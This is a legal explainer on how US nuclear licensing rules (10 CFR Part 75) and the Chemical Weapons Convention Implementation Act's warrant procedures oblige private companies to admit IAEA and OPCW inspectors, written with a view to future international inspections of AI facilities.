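# How national licenses and warrants oblige private firms to admit international inspectors

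## Why do international inspectors need national law to enter a private company?

International inspection is one way for countries to check each other's promises about dangerous technology. An international organization sends staff to a plant, laboratory or storage site to compare what they find with what the government has reported. The two best-known inspecting bodies are the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that nuclear material stays in peaceful use, and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which checks that countries keep to the Chemical Weapons Convention. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari) puts the IAEA's workload at about 3,000 verification activities a year across more than 1,300 facilities, and the OPCW's enforcement staff at about 100.

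An inspection treaty binds the governments that join it, but many of the plants on the inspectors' lists belong to private companies. The owner of a plant has no duty to the inspectors until national law creates one through a statute, a regulation, a license or a contract.

### From a government's promise to a company's duty

The *Agreement Between The United States of America and The International Atomic Energy Agency*, published online by the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, places its domestic duties on "the United States". It governs safeguards, the IAEA's term for the accounting, monitoring and inspection it uses to check nuclear material. Article 49 requires the United States to "arrange that records are kept" for the nuclear material at each plant, and Article 50 requires it to arrange for inspectors to examine them. But power companies and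 fuel manufacturers hold those records, so American law must require the companies to keep them and show them to inspectors.

According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Implementing IAEA Safeguards*, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Energy Reorganization Act and a set of executive orders give the NRC, which licenses civilian nuclear plants, the job of carrying out the safeguards agreement. The NRC does so through a regulation, 10 CFR Part 75, which applies to its licensees. The rule is old but still in use. In May 2026 the commission released its *OMB 30 day FRN Package for renewal of 10 CFR Part 75* (2026), the paperwork for continuing to collect information under the rule.

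The United States took longer to pass a law for chemical inspections. It ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, and Congress passed the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act in 1998. In between, the country had promised access that no statute yet required chemical companies to give. Article VII of the convention relies on national legislation to create that duty, requiring each party to adopt the necessary measures "in accordance with its constitutional processes".

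Once Congress passes a statute to implement a treaty, American courts apply the statute, which can be narrower than the treaty. *Bond v. United States and Congress's Role in Implementing Treaties* discusses a Supreme Court case that did not involve inspectors. A microbiologist had smeared toxic chemicals on the mailbox and doorknob of her husband's lover, who suffered a burned thumb, and federal prosecutors charged her under the 1998 act. The Court held that the act did not cover so local a crime, because judges must read federal statutes in light of the constitutional division of power between the federal government and the states. The essay cites legal scholar Jean Galbraith's concern that this method could create a gap between a treaty and the law meant to carry it out. It finds no breach of the convention in this case, because the convention lets each country decide whether state or federal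 authorities enforce it. Still, an inspector's treaty right to enter a factory generally extends only as far as the domestic statute allows.

The State Department seems to have had this in mind when it presented the Additional Protocol, a later supplement to the nuclear agreement that widens the IAEA's access. The department's article-by-article analysis, *U.S.-IAEA Safeguards Agreement*, records that the administration intended to have the regulatory framework in place before the protocol entered into force.

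### What the inspectors check, and who owns it

An IAEA inspection resembles an audit. The plant's operator records how much uranium or plutonium enters, leaves and remains, the government passes the figures on, and inspectors check them. The NRC's *U.S. – IAEA Safeguards Agreement* says that inspectors review records, take independent measurements, verify the plant's design, and use seals, surveillance and unattended monitoring equipment between visits. They also confirm that the plant serves only its declared peaceful purpose. In the United States, this work takes them onto corporate property, because Congress opened nuclear power to private firms in 1954 on terms that included a federal license. CNN's *Nuclear Power/IAEA Fast Facts* (2026) counts more than 94 operating U.S. reactors, and power companies run most of them. Reactor fuel factories are also commercial businesses.

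The OPCW's inspectors check what companies have declared about certain chemicals. The convention sorts these into three schedules, from substances with little use outside weapons (Schedule 1) to chemicals that industry makes in bulk (Schedule 3), such as phosgene, a poison gas of the First World War that is also used to make common plastics. Under *Part 716*, the routine inspection regulation of the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), a plant is open to inspection if it makes, processes or uses more than 10 metric tons a year of most Schedule 2 chemicals, or makes more than 200 metric tons of a Schedule 3 chemical. Even a plant that makes only ordinary organic chemicals, on none of the schedules, can be subject to inspection above 200 metric tons. Inspectors verify that the plant's activities match its declaration and that nobody is secretly making Schedule 1 chemicals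 there. This requires access to private plants, but an American company needs no general federal license to make chemicals, so Congress had no existing permit to which it could attach a duty to admit inspectors.

### Why the United States accepts inspection at all

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, requires safeguards only of countries without nuclear weapons. The United States, as a recognized nuclear-weapon state, did not have to accept them and did so largely for commercial reasons. According to the Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, Japan and the non-nuclear members of the European Community objected during the 1967 negotiations that inspections would interrupt their plants and expose their trade secrets, while American competitors would face neither problem. On December 2, 1967, President Johnson responded by offering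 to let the IAEA apply safeguards to all nuclear activities in the United States except those "with direct national security significance". Britain made a similar offer two days later, and the two offers helped bring the industrial countries into the treaty.

The offer became a formal agreement, which was signed on November 18, 1977, and took effect on December 9, 1980. According to its preamble, the purpose was to encourage countries to join the NPT by showing them that safeguards would not put them "at a commercial disadvantage". IAEA inspection of an American reactor was therefore never mainly meant to detect bomb-making, which the United States does lawfully at other sites. The United States may even withdraw material from a safeguarded plant if it follows the agreed procedures.

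The United States alone decides which plants are eligible, and it can take a plant off the list if it becomes associated with national security work. The IAEA then chooses which of the listed plants to inspect, and it has never been expected to inspect them all. Diplomats worked out in the early 1970s that the United States and Britain would have as many eligible plants as all the non-nuclear states combined, so inspecting every one would have doubled the IAEA's safeguards budget. An Australian proposal settled the matter by concentrating full inspections on plants of advanced design or of importance to international competition.

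Because the United States volunteered for IAEA inspections, its nuclear arrangement is a somewhat weak test of what inspectors can demand from a great power. But the government made that choice, and a power company whose reactor the IAEA selects has no right of its own to withdraw President Johnson's offer.

All parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention accept the same ban and the same system of declarations and inspections. The convention has no equivalent of the nuclear-weapon state, so an American chemical plant is open to the OPCW on the same treaty terms as a German or Indian one.

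### Licenses, consent and warrants

A license is official permission to do something that the law otherwise forbids, such as driving a car on public roads. A license condition is a term the holder must meet while using that permission, like the requirement that some drivers wear glasses. In a license model, a company must admit international inspectors as a condition of its license to operate.

Consent is permission freely given by someone entitled to give it. A homeowner who is free to refuse a city inspector but lets him look at the wiring has consented. If the owner refuses, officials may need a warrant, a judge's order allowing them to enter anyway. Under a warrant model, a company may refuse international inspectors, and the government must then go to a judge. The legal background is the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, which prohibits unreasonable searches and protects business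 premises as well as homes.

A search warrant can be administrative or criminal. To get an administrative warrant, officials must show that they used neutral criteria to choose the place for a regulatory inspection, but they need no evidence of a crime. For example, a housing inspector whom a landlord has turned away can point out that every building on the street is due for its periodic check. Criminal warrants have a higher standard, so police who want to search a garage for a stolen car must give the judge good reason to believe that a crime took place and that the garage holds evidence of it.

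The chemical regulations use both administrative and criminal warrants. If a company refuses a routine inspection, a planned check of a declared site, BIS seeks an administrative warrant. A challenge inspection takes place when one country requests it because it suspects another of breaking the convention, and it can extend to places that never had to file a declaration. If a company refuses a challenge inspection, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant under *Part 717* of its regulations. The government therefore needs more evidence to get inspectors in when a country is suspected of a violation than when the check is routine.

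### One request, from The Hague to the plant

Suppose the OPCW chooses to inspect an American plant that uses a Schedule 2 chemical. Its Technical Secretariat, which employs the inspectors, notifies the US National Authority (the State Department) rather than the plant, at least 48 hours before the team is due on site. Under BIS rules, the National Authority then sends written notice to the plant's owner and operator within six hours, or as soon as possible after that. The notice includes the type of inspection, the basis for choosing the plant, the dates and the inspectors' names. BIS also sends its own notification to ask for the company's consent. If the company has not agreed within four hours of receiving it, BIS seeks a warrant.

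The timetable is tight. If the National Authority and the company both use all their time, ten of the 48 hours will have passed before BIS knows it needs a warrant from a judge. The OPCW gives 120 hours' notice for the bulk chemicals of Schedule 3, but it can give only 24 hours' notice before its team lands in the United States for a routine inspection of a Schedule 1 facility.

If the company agrees, BIS can send an advance team to help it prepare. The inspectors arrive with a BIS escort, which stays with them throughout. The plant's staff first give them a briefing, which may last no more than three hours. According to BIS's *Lessons learned from industry inspections*, the inspectors usually then drive around the site, which officials call the "windshield tour", and review the records. The bureau advises companies to explain anything that might look like a sign of weapons work, such as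 guard dogs, decontamination equipment or blast protection, since many American plants have these for innocent reasons. The head of the American escort team decides whether a request to see a particular building or document is reasonable. At a Schedule 2 plant, the inspection ends within 96 hours unless the two teams agree to extend it.

The nuclear route also begins with a notice to the government. The IAEA gives the United States at least a week's notice of a routine inspection of a power reactor, but need give only 24 hours for plants that handle plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 percent. It can also make some routine inspections unannounced. For an announced visit, the NRC immediately sends the licensee the notice and instructions, and NRC staff attend to oversee the inspection. The licensee provides security and safety escorts and the records the inspectors request, and no official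 asks for its consent at any stage.

Inspectors have limited powers once inside. Under Article 85 of the safeguards agreement, an IAEA inspector may not operate any part of a plant or direct its staff to do so. If a valve needs turning, the inspector must ask the operator to turn it. Neither the IAEA nor the OPCW has police, so if a company refuses entry, only American officials using American law can compel it to admit the inspectors.

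### When the company says no

Inspectors of artificial intelligence would face the same problem. Andersson Sundén and colleagues take a future AI treaty as given and propose a new organization for it, modeled on the OPCW partly because of how the OPCW involves industry. The organization would rely first on continuous monitoring of things like power use and chip exports, and would add on-site inspections, including routine visits to the most important facilities. The companies that own these sites would have made no promise to the inspectors, so domestic law would still have to give the inspectors access.

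American law offers two models that AI inspections could borrow. A chemical company may refuse entry even when the United States and the OPCW have already agreed on detailed procedures for inspecting its plant, and the government must then persuade a judge to issue a warrant in the hours that remain. A nuclear licensee that refuses breaks the rules under which it operates and must answer to the agency that licenses it. How well either model would work for AI depends on what happens, in law and in practice, when a company refuses.

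## How does 10 CFR Part 75 make admitting IAEA inspectors a licensee's duty?

Part 75 is in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations, which contains the federal rules on energy. The NRC published the original version on July 31, 1980, about four months before the safeguards agreement took effect. The current text, *Safeguards on Nuclear Material* in eCFR, the government's online edition, covers information about nuclear material and access to the places that hold it.

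### The authority behind the rule

The rule opens with a list of the statutes that authorize it, mostly sections of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. Sections 53 and 63 cover licenses for special nuclear material (plutonium and enriched uranium) and source material (such as natural uranium). Sections 103 and 104 cover licenses for reactors and similar plants. Section 161 gives the NRC its general power to make rules, and sections 223 and 234 provide the criminal and civil penalties. Section 122 requires the NRC to give maximum effect to the policies in US international arrangements.

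The NRC could use these provisions to require licensees to admit IAEA inspectors because it sets the terms of the licenses it issues. Congress did not have such inspectors in mind when it wrote any of the provisions, and the IAEA was founded only in 1957.

The connection to foreign policy also makes the rule easier to change. Federal agencies must normally publish a proposed rule and invite comments on it, but the Administrative Procedure Act exempts rules that involve a foreign affairs function. The NRC (2018) relied on that exemption when it extended Part 75 to US territories in the Caribbean, and the change took effect about a month after publication. The commission could presumably add to a power company's inspection duties without first inviting its comments.

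### Who the rule covers

Section 75.2(a) applies the rule to everyone licensed by the NRC or by an Agreement State, a state that has taken over part of the NRC's licensing work. It also covers anyone who has applied to build a nuclear plant or to receive nuclear material, so a company can have duties before it receives any uranium. The wording even includes a hospital licensed to use medical isotopes, although the IAEA will probably never contact it. Most of the accounting duties begin only when the NRC notifies a particular plant.

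The rule was narrower in its 2002 edition, NRC's *Safeguards on Nuclear Material*, which applied mainly to licensees whose plants were already on the list of sites open to the IAEA.

Section 75.2(b) excludes from Part 75 any facility or location that the US government has determined to be associated with activities or information "of direct national security significance". The rule does not define that phrase or set out a procedure for a company to claim or contest the exclusion. If a commercial fuel plant took on secret work for the Navy, the government could close the plant to inspectors, but the company could not do so itself by citing the contract.

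Part 75 also leaves out the Department of Energy's own sites, except those the law puts under NRC licensing. It therefore does not cover the storage vault at Savannah River, a government site that the IAEA has inspected.

Section 75.3 lets the NRC exempt a licensee from particular requirements, but only if the exemption is consistent with the safeguards agreements. The commission therefore cannot use this power to excuse a company from something the United States has promised the IAEA.

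### How a plant gets its notice

The IAEA may choose plants for safeguards only from the Eligible Facilities List. Under section 75.4, the list in force is the one that the Secretary of State last submitted to Congress and that Congress did not disapprove. It held close to 300 facilities, according to the NRC's *IAEA Safeguards* page, last updated in December 2020. The NRC says more than 250 of its licensees' facilities are eligible.

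The IAEA can select a listed plant for full safeguards, including inspections, under Article 39(b) of the safeguards agreement. It can instead select a plant for reporting only, under a separate document called the Initial Protocol. The company then sends in its accounts of nuclear material but receives no inspectors. An enrichment plant in New Mexico and three fuel factories were selected for reporting only in 2020.

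Section 75.7(a) requires the NRC to notify the company of its selection in writing, and the notice stays in effect until the NRC withdraws it in writing. Part 75 gives the company no vote on the listing or the selection.

### Describing the plant

The IAEA cannot plan its checks without knowing how the plant works. Section 75.10 therefore requires the company to describe the site, usually on an IAEA form called a Design Information Questionnaire. The company must give:

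- the plant's purpose, capacity and location
- the layout of the important equipment and the path that nuclear material takes through it
- the features that help with accounting, containment and surveillance
- the procedures for measuring material and taking inventory
- a map of the site, with the size and use of each building

The NRC sets the deadline. In 2002 the company had at least 45 days to reply, but the current text contains no minimum.

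If the license lists a type of plant modification as significant for safeguards, the company must tell the NRC at least 180 days before starting work on it, unless the commission approves a shorter period for an emergency or other unforeseen situation. The 2002 rule required notice 70 days before the work was finished.

Officials use the questionnaire to divide the plant into "material balance areas". The plant measures what enters and leaves each area and counts what remains. It takes the measurements at "key measurement points", such as where uranium arrives or where finished fuel awaits shipment. A company can also propose a special area around a commercially sensitive process step.

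### How the license comes to include the inspection terms

The company, the NRC, other federal agencies and the IAEA then hold a series of meetings about how safeguards will work at the plant. These meetings produce the facility attachment, which sets the arrangements for that site. Only the United States and the IAEA are parties to it, so the attachment alone would not bind the company that owns the plant.

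Under Section 75.15(b), the NRC solves this by amending the plant's license. The amendment can refer to the attachment or spell out its terms, and it covers matters such as the boundaries of the material balance areas, what loss of material the company must report, and what the company must do when an inspector asks. After the amendment, a company that ignores those terms violates its license.

Before the United States agrees to the attachment, section 75.15(e) gives the company "a reasonable opportunity" to help develop it and to comment on the draft. The NRC says it is responsible for representing its licensees' concerns to the IAEA, including those about trade secrets and interruptions to plant operations. The drafting stage is probably the best time for a company to raise a good technical objection.

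If the company still does not accept the license amendment, section 75.15(d) provides that "an order modifying the license would be issued" under the NRC's rules of practice. The commission can therefore impose the same terms without the company's agreement. The 2002 text already contained this provision, as section 75.8(d).

The license model relies heavily on this clause. Without it, a company could delay inspections by refusing to sign, and the government would have to find another legal way into the plant.

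The NRC's rules of practice allow a licensee to contest an order at a hearing. The commission recently rewrote those rules to speed up disputes over licenses. According to the National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear*, the new rules sort contested cases into three tracks, with most license amendments on a schedule of around 12 months, and apply to proceedings announced from December 3, 2026. The tracks do not cover enforcement proceedings. A dispute over an amendment that the NRC has imposed on an unwilling licensee looks more like enforcement than an ordinary amendment request, so the new timetable may not help the IAEA much.

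### The records behind an inspection

Because an IAEA inspection is largely an audit, Part 75 also regulates the plant's records. Section 75.21 requires a plant that has received notice to keep written accounting procedures. For each batch, its records must identify the material and give its weight, in grams for plutonium and enriched uranium and in kilograms for natural uranium. The company must keep these records for at least five years.

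The company must also send regular reports to the NRC, which passes them to the IAEA. Its first inventory is due within 20 days of the date it describes. When nuclear material leaves the plant, the company must report it by the close of the next working day. It must report a delivery within 10 days and the results of each physical stocktaking within 30. It must telephone the NRC immediately if more material goes missing than the license allows, or if a damaged container could have let someone remove material.

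A company generally has to give 20 days' notice before preparing a shipment of nuclear material to an American site outside the Eligible Facilities List. The notice matters because the material is moving from a place the IAEA may inspect to one it may not. The same notice period applies to larger exports to countries without nuclear weapons.

### What happens at the gate

As of July 2026, Section 75.8 provides for three kinds of inspection at a selected facility (eCFR, *IAEA inspections*).

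Inspectors use an ad hoc inspection to check the plant's description of itself and its first inventory, or to see what has changed since then. They can also use one to identify material that is about to leave the country or has just arrived. A routine inspection follows the facility attachment: inspectors verify the material, the records and the design of the plant at places the attachment has specified. A special inspection can go further. It may take place at any site open to the other inspections, and at additional places where the NRC "finds access to be necessary" after the IAEA has asked. (The Additional Protocol adds complementary access, which has its own rules.)

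Under section 75.8(b), the NRC notifies the company in writing when the IAEA gives notice of a visit. If the visit would unduly disrupt the plant, or if key staff are away, the company should consult the NRC immediately. A company in the middle of a difficult refueling could use this clause to ask for another date, but not to cancel the inspection.

Section 75.8(c) requires the company to admit an inspector who has IAEA credentials if the NRC has told the company, in writing or electronically, that this person may inspect on those dates. If someone arrives claiming to represent the IAEA, the company must telephone the NRC within one hour about the person's credentials, and it "shall not admit the person" until the NRC has confirmed them.

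So a company can break the rule by refusing an inspector or by admitting one whose visit the NRC has not cleared, even if the inspector's IAEA credentials are genuine. The rule was somewhat looser in 2002, when a company had to recognize an inspector with IAEA credentials who arrived with an NRC employee. If an inspector came alone, the NRC could confirm the credentials for a set term instead of a particular visit.

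Section 75.8(d) creates the main duty, which is to give the IAEA the opportunity to conduct "an NRC-approved inspection". An NRC employee accompanies the inspectors at all times, and the company may also send its own people. Under the section, nobody should delay the inspectors or obstruct their work.

Under sections 75.8(e) and (f), inspectors may examine the plant's accounting and operating records, check that its instruments work, and watch the staff take measurements and samples. They may obtain duplicate samples, which the company must ship to an address the inspector gives. The same sections also let the IAEA arrange to use its own measuring and surveillance equipment and put seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them. The company may also have to make extra measurements or recalibrate its instruments. But under section 75.8(j), none of this requires a plant to carry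 out an operation that would violate its license or an NRC order.

### The NRC as gatekeeper

Section 75.8 gives the IAEA no power of its own over the company. The NRC approves the inspection, clears the inspector, supplies the escort and decides whether a special inspection may extend to a new place. Inspectors may also perform "other measures" only if the NRC has approved them. A company that opens its records to an inspector is therefore carrying out a duty it owes to the NRC.

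This arrangement benefits companies because they deal with an agency they already know. But if the NRC declines to approve an inspection, section 75.8(d) does not require the company to admit the inspectors, and the IAEA has to take the matter up with the US government under the safeguards agreement. The license model is good at making companies cooperate with inspections their government wants, but it does little to help inspectors if the government objects.

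The NRC also represents licensees' concerns in talks with the IAEA, and it punishes licensees that later refuse to comply. These roles can conflict, but the first can also encourage compliance. A regulator who understands how a fuel plant runs can often find a less disruptive way for inspectors to get the same measurement, which gives the company less reason to resist.

### Who pays

Under section 75.46, the IAEA reimburses a company for extraordinary expenses that result from a specific IAEA request, if the IAEA agreed in advance to pay. It also pays for additional measurements or samples that an inspector specifically requests. The NRC tells the company which expenses qualify and how to document the requests, and helps it get reimbursed.

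The clause does not mention ordinary costs, such as staff time spent on records or escorting inspectors, so the company presumably bears them. PolicyRisk's *US-IAEA Nuclear Safeguards Paper Trail Extended* reports an NRC estimate of 3,234 hours of paperwork a year for 10 respondents, or about 323 hours each, which is a fairly small burden for a business that runs a nuclear plant. Changes to the building could cost much more, so the NRC encourages designers to plan for safeguards before construction begins.

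### What a refusal can cost

Sections 75.51 and 75.53 give the government several ways to respond to a violation:

| Response | Clause | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| Injunction | 75.51(a) | The NRC asks a court to prevent a violation of the Atomic Energy Act, or of a rule or order under it. |
| Civil penalty | 75.51(b) | The NRC imposes a fine under section 234 of the Act and can get a court order for payment. |
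| Compliance order | 75.51(c) | The NRC orders the company to comply or to stop the violation. |
| Action against the license | 75.51(c) | The NRC modifies, suspends or revokes a license that it issued. |
| Criminal penalty | 75.53 | The criminal provisions of section 223 apply to a willful violation or a conspiracy to commit one. |

Orders and fines are probably the more realistic of these threats, because the NRC seems unlikely to shut down a working power reactor over one missed inspection. Losing the license would be the most drastic, since a company cannot lawfully operate its plant without one.

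Section 75.51(c) limits license suspension to NRC licensees, though Part 75 also imposes duties on others. A company licensed by an Agreement State can face an NRC order, but it cannot lose its state license through NRC enforcement. The states cannot make up for this with their own inspection rules, because the NRC has reserved this part of nuclear regulation for itself.

Whether a company can face criminal penalties depends on which section it violated. Section 75.53(b) lists parts of the rule that carry no criminal penalty, including the sections on NRC notices (75.7) and facility attachments (75.15). Section 75.8 is not on that list, so a company that willfully turns away an authorized inspector could face prosecution. Section 75.53(c) makes an exception for anything that implements the Additional Protocol.

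None of these clauses authorizes the NRC or the IAEA to enter a site by force. If a company keeps refusing, the commission may well ask a court for an injunction, so the license model can also involve a judge. But by then the company would already be violating a federal rule, and it would have to consider how its refusal might affect the rest of its business with the NRC.

### Recent changes to the rule

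The duty to admit inspectors has changed little in recent years, even though the NRC has been rewriting much of its rulebook. The 2018 amendment was the last to extend the duty to a new group, holders of small amounts of nuclear material in Puerto Rico, the US Virgin Islands and other Caribbean territories. The IAEA had urged countries to give up an older arrangement that suspended most reporting and access there. The NRC expected the amendment to affect about 25 organizations and had identified nine. Some hold only material such as depleted uranium used as radiation shielding, but they must now allow ad hoc and special inspections. Their duty comes from possessing the material, which shows that the NRC can write an access rule without tying it to a plant's operating license.

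On May 23, 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, which required the NRC to complete a "wholesale revision" of its regulations within 18 months. One early result was the Sunset Rule, which put expiry dates on some provisions. The NRC (2025) published a proposed version in December 2025. The rule had a minor effect on Part 75, adding an expiry date of January 8, 2027, to section 75.5, under which only a written interpretation by the NRC's General Counsel, or one the commission has specifically authorized, can bind the commission. The NRC may extend that date by up to five years. If the section lapses, companies could find it harder to know which interpretations of the rule to rely on, but they would still have to admit inspectors.

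The March 2026 amendment came with Part 53, a new licensing system for advanced reactors that took effect on April 29, according to the Nuclear Energy Institute (2026), the industry's trade association. The NRC added Part 53 to the definitions in section 75.4, so a plant licensed under it counts as a facility, just as older plants do.

A proposed rule for very small reactors, published in the Federal Register (2026) on May 1, would create a new Part 57 and add it to the same definitions. The proposed wording omits the references to Part 53 that the NRC had added a month earlier. This looks like a drafting error, and the commission should fix it before issuing a final rule.

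The largest open question is how a further proposal on reactor licensing, decommissioning and oversight would change Part 75. NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300*, a table last updated in March 2026, lists Part 75 among the rules the proposal would amend but does not indicate which sections. The table gave June 5 as the planned publication date, and section 75.8 still had its 2018 wording in mid-July. Two other large NRC proposals, *Modernizing Materials Licensing* and *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, do not include Part 75 among the rules they would change.

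### A fuel plant that says no

Suppose a company makes reactor fuel at a plant on the Eligible Facilities List, and the IAEA selects the plant for full safeguards. The NRC sends the company written notice under section 75.7(a). The company fills in the design questionnaire required by section 75.10 and learns during the talks that the IAEA wants a surveillance camera above one of its production lines.

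The company dislikes the camera. Section 75.15(e) lets it comment on the draft attachment, so it suggests that seals on the storage containers would work just as well. The NRC takes the suggestion to the IAEA, which is not persuaded, and the United States agrees to an attachment that includes the camera. The NRC then proposes to amend the plant's license under section 75.15(b), and the company refuses to accept the amendment.

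Refusing the camera is not a crime, because section 75.53(b) exempts section 75.15 from criminal penalties. If the company refuses, the NRC orders the change to its license under section 75.15(d). The company can contest the order, but if it loses, it must let the IAEA arrange to install the equipment under section 75.8(f).

Some months later, the NRC notifies the company of a routine inspection under section 75.8(b). The company does not ask for another date. When the inspector arrives, a guard turns her away on the plant manager's instructions.

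If the NRC had not confirmed her credentials, section 75.8(c) would have required the guard to turn her away. But the NRC had cleared her for that day, and one of its employees is standing beside her, so the company has violated section 75.8(d). The NRC can order the company to admit her or begin action against its license under section 75.51(c), seek an injunction under section 75.51(a), and pursue a fine under section 75.51(b). Because the manager knew about the inspection and gave the instruction deliberately, prosecutors could also consider a criminal case under section 75.53(a). If the guard had instead misread the visitor list, the refusal would hardly count as willful, and a telephone call to the NRC would probably settle it.

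## How does the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act admit inspectors without a license?

Chemical companies need no general federal license, so Congress had to find another way to get inspectors into their plants. It ruled out using federal contracts as leverage, though many of these companies sell to the government. Section 102 of the *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* bars the government from requiring anyone to waive a constitutional right, for any purpose related to the convention, as a condition of a federal contract or of "any benefit from the United States".

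The Pentagon therefore cannot require a supplier to waive in advance any constitutional right it has to refuse OPCW inspectors. Section 102 might also apply to permits, such as those for discharging waste. The Act's definitions, in *Title 22* of the U.S. Code, do not include "benefit", so a company could argue that a permit is one. If a court agreed, no agency could copy the nuclear arrangement by requiring such a waiver in a chemical plant's permit, unless Congress changed the law.

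The Act relies on declarations rather than licenses. Companies that handle listed chemicals above certain amounts must report what they made and what they plan to make. The Commerce Department's first draft of the rules, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (1999), set the reporting threshold for a Schedule 3 chemical at 30 metric tons a year. Routine inspections begin at 200 metric tons, so a fairly small producer may have to file a declaration without ever being inspected. For Schedule 2 chemicals, the inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold. A company becomes subject to inspection because of what it makes, and the OPCW learns where to find it from its declaration.

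In June 1999, eight months after Congress passed the Act, President Clinton signed Executive Order 13128, which let the Secretary of Commerce obtain and execute warrants. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Chemical Weapons Convention Regulations* (2006), the first binding rules appeared on December 30, 1999, and the bureau revised them in April 2006. The rules cover private industry but not sites belonging to the Defense and Energy Departments.

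### Notice and escorts

Section 6724 of Title 22 requires the National Authority to give a plant separate written notice of each inspection, although the inspectors can come and go during the visit without a new one. If officials cannot reach anyone in charge, they may post the notice prominently at the site. On arrival, the head of the OPCW team and the federal employees with it must show their credentials.

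Section 6723 of the U.S. Code also requires an FBI special agent to accompany every visit, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons, and forbids employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration to take part. Congress presumably wanted to reassure companies that a treaty inspection would not turn into a pollution or workplace safety inspection, a prospect that might have given them a good reason to refuse.

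The President can object to an individual inspector, and no court may review the objection. The Act requires him to give great weight to a reasonable belief that the person has taken part in terrorism, has done something that would be a felony in the United States, or would put the country's security or "economic well-being" at risk. A company that suspects an inspector of working for a foreign competitor would have to raise its concern with the government.

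Once inside, the team may examine anything on the premises that is relevant to compliance, including records, processes, controls, buildings and vehicles. The Act exempts some business information, such as prices and research data, unless the convention requires access to it.

### The right to refuse and the judge's checklist

Section 6725 requires the government to ask for consent before any inspection. The owner, operator or person in charge has four hours to respond and may withhold consent "for any reason or no reason".

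Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Initial and Routine Inspections of Declared Facilities*, a company that consents to an inspection must open any area, item or record that the inspectors need for their task and let them interview its staff. However, it may not show them technology under arms export controls without government permission. The rule equates this access with what is available under the Act's warrant section, so a company does not give inspectors extra access by consenting.

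If the company refuses, the government can ask a federal magistrate judge for a warrant. Under the U.S. Code the government "may" seek one, but the BIS rule commits the bureau to doing so. The proceeding is *ex parte*, meaning that the judge hears only the government and the company has no right to appear. Only the government can ask for a different procedure.

For a routine inspection, the government must submit an affidavit, a sworn written statement, that covers eight points:

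- the convention is in force for the United States
- the site has a duty to file declarations and is open to routine inspection
- the purpose of the visit is the one that the Act sets for that class of chemical
- the items, documents and areas that the inspectors will search or seize
- the visit keeps within the yearly ceilings on inspections
- the OPCW chose the site by the convention's procedures
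- the earliest start and latest finish of the inspection
- the inspection will stay within the convention's time limits, unless the company agrees to a longer one

At a private Schedule 1 facility, inspectors check that the plant makes no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that its declared quantities are correct and fit their stated purpose, and that nobody is diverting the material. At a Schedule 3 plant, they check only that its activities match its declarations.

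For a warrant to inspect a site for Schedule 2, Schedule 3 or ordinary organic chemicals, the affidavit must show that the site has had no more than one routine inspection that calendar year. This allows a warrant for a second visit but not a third, which matches the limit of two visits a year in the BIS rules. For Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemicals, the new visit must also not take the number of routine inspections in the United States above 20 for the year. Read literally, this limit counts every routine inspection in the country, including those at Schedule 1 and Schedule 2 sites. BIS counts only inspections of Schedule 3 and ordinary organic chemical plants, in line with the convention, which seems the more sensible reading.

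The selection test also depends on the chemical. The OPCW chooses Schedule 3 plants by lottery, usually with special software, and weights the lottery by fair geographical spread and by what it knows about each declared site. For Schedule 2 plants, the OPCW must give "due consideration" to the risk posed by the chemical and the site. A Schedule 1 inspection must be no longer or more intensive than the risk justifies, and the affidavit must account for earlier visits that year.

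If the affidavit covers the eight points, the judge "shall promptly issue" the warrant, without deciding whether the inspection is worthwhile or the company seems trustworthy. She can refuse if the affidavit shows two earlier visits that year or leaves out how the OPCW chose the site.

Congress limited the judge to a short checklist because the inspectors may already be on their way, and a long hearing could put the United States in breach of the convention. The checklist also carries little risk for the company, because most of its points repeat limits that the OPCW has to respect anyway. However, the Act doesn't define "promptly" in hours, so the timetable depends on the judge's cooperation.

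If a company insists on a warrant, the warrant must name the items, areas and dates and, where the government knows them, the people on the team. The company may also gain some control over the length of the visit. When a company consents to an inspection without a warrant, the head of the American escort team only needs to consult it before agreeing to an extension. The affidavit for a warrant must promise to keep to the convention's time limit unless the company agrees to exceed it.

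A company that objects to the whole system can sue. Under section 6763 of the U.S. Code, anyone subject to a search under the Act may challenge its constitutionality in court. Congress told the courts to give such cases priority over nearly all other civil business, but only until the end of 2000. As the BIS rules appeared on the second-to-last day of 1999, this fast lane was open for only about a year after companies knew the details. A lawsuit on the ordinary timetable would probably outlast the inspection by months or years. (Whether the Constitution required warrants here at all is a separate question.)

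### A Schedule 3 plant refuses

Suppose a company in Texas makes 900 metric tons a year of phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical used to make pesticides and flame retardants. The company has filed its declarations on time. The lottery in The Hague picks its plant, which has not been inspected this year. The United States has had 11 inspections that count toward the ceiling of 20.

At 9 a.m. Washington time on a Wednesday, the Technical Secretariat notifies the State Department that a team will arrive at the plant in 120 hours, at 9 a.m. on Monday. This is the minimum notice for this class of plant.

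By 3 p.m. on Wednesday, six hours into the process, the State Department has sent the company written notice. BIS immediately sends its own notification, asking whether the company consents and whether it wants help from an advance team. The company must answer by 7 p.m. The plant manager replies, without giving a reason, that the company does not consent.

BIS lawyers prepare the affidavit on Thursday. Most of it is easy to write, because the company's declaration shows that the plant is above 200 metric tons, and the OPCW's notice describes how it selected the plant. The lawyers add that this would be the plant's first routine inspection of the year and the country's twelfth under the ceiling. The BIS advance team is probably in the area by then, since it usually arrives one or two days after the OPCW's notice.

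At 9 a.m. on Friday, 48 hours into the process, a magistrate judge reads the affidavit with only the government's lawyers present and signs the warrant. This leaves 72 hours before the deadline, including a weekend.

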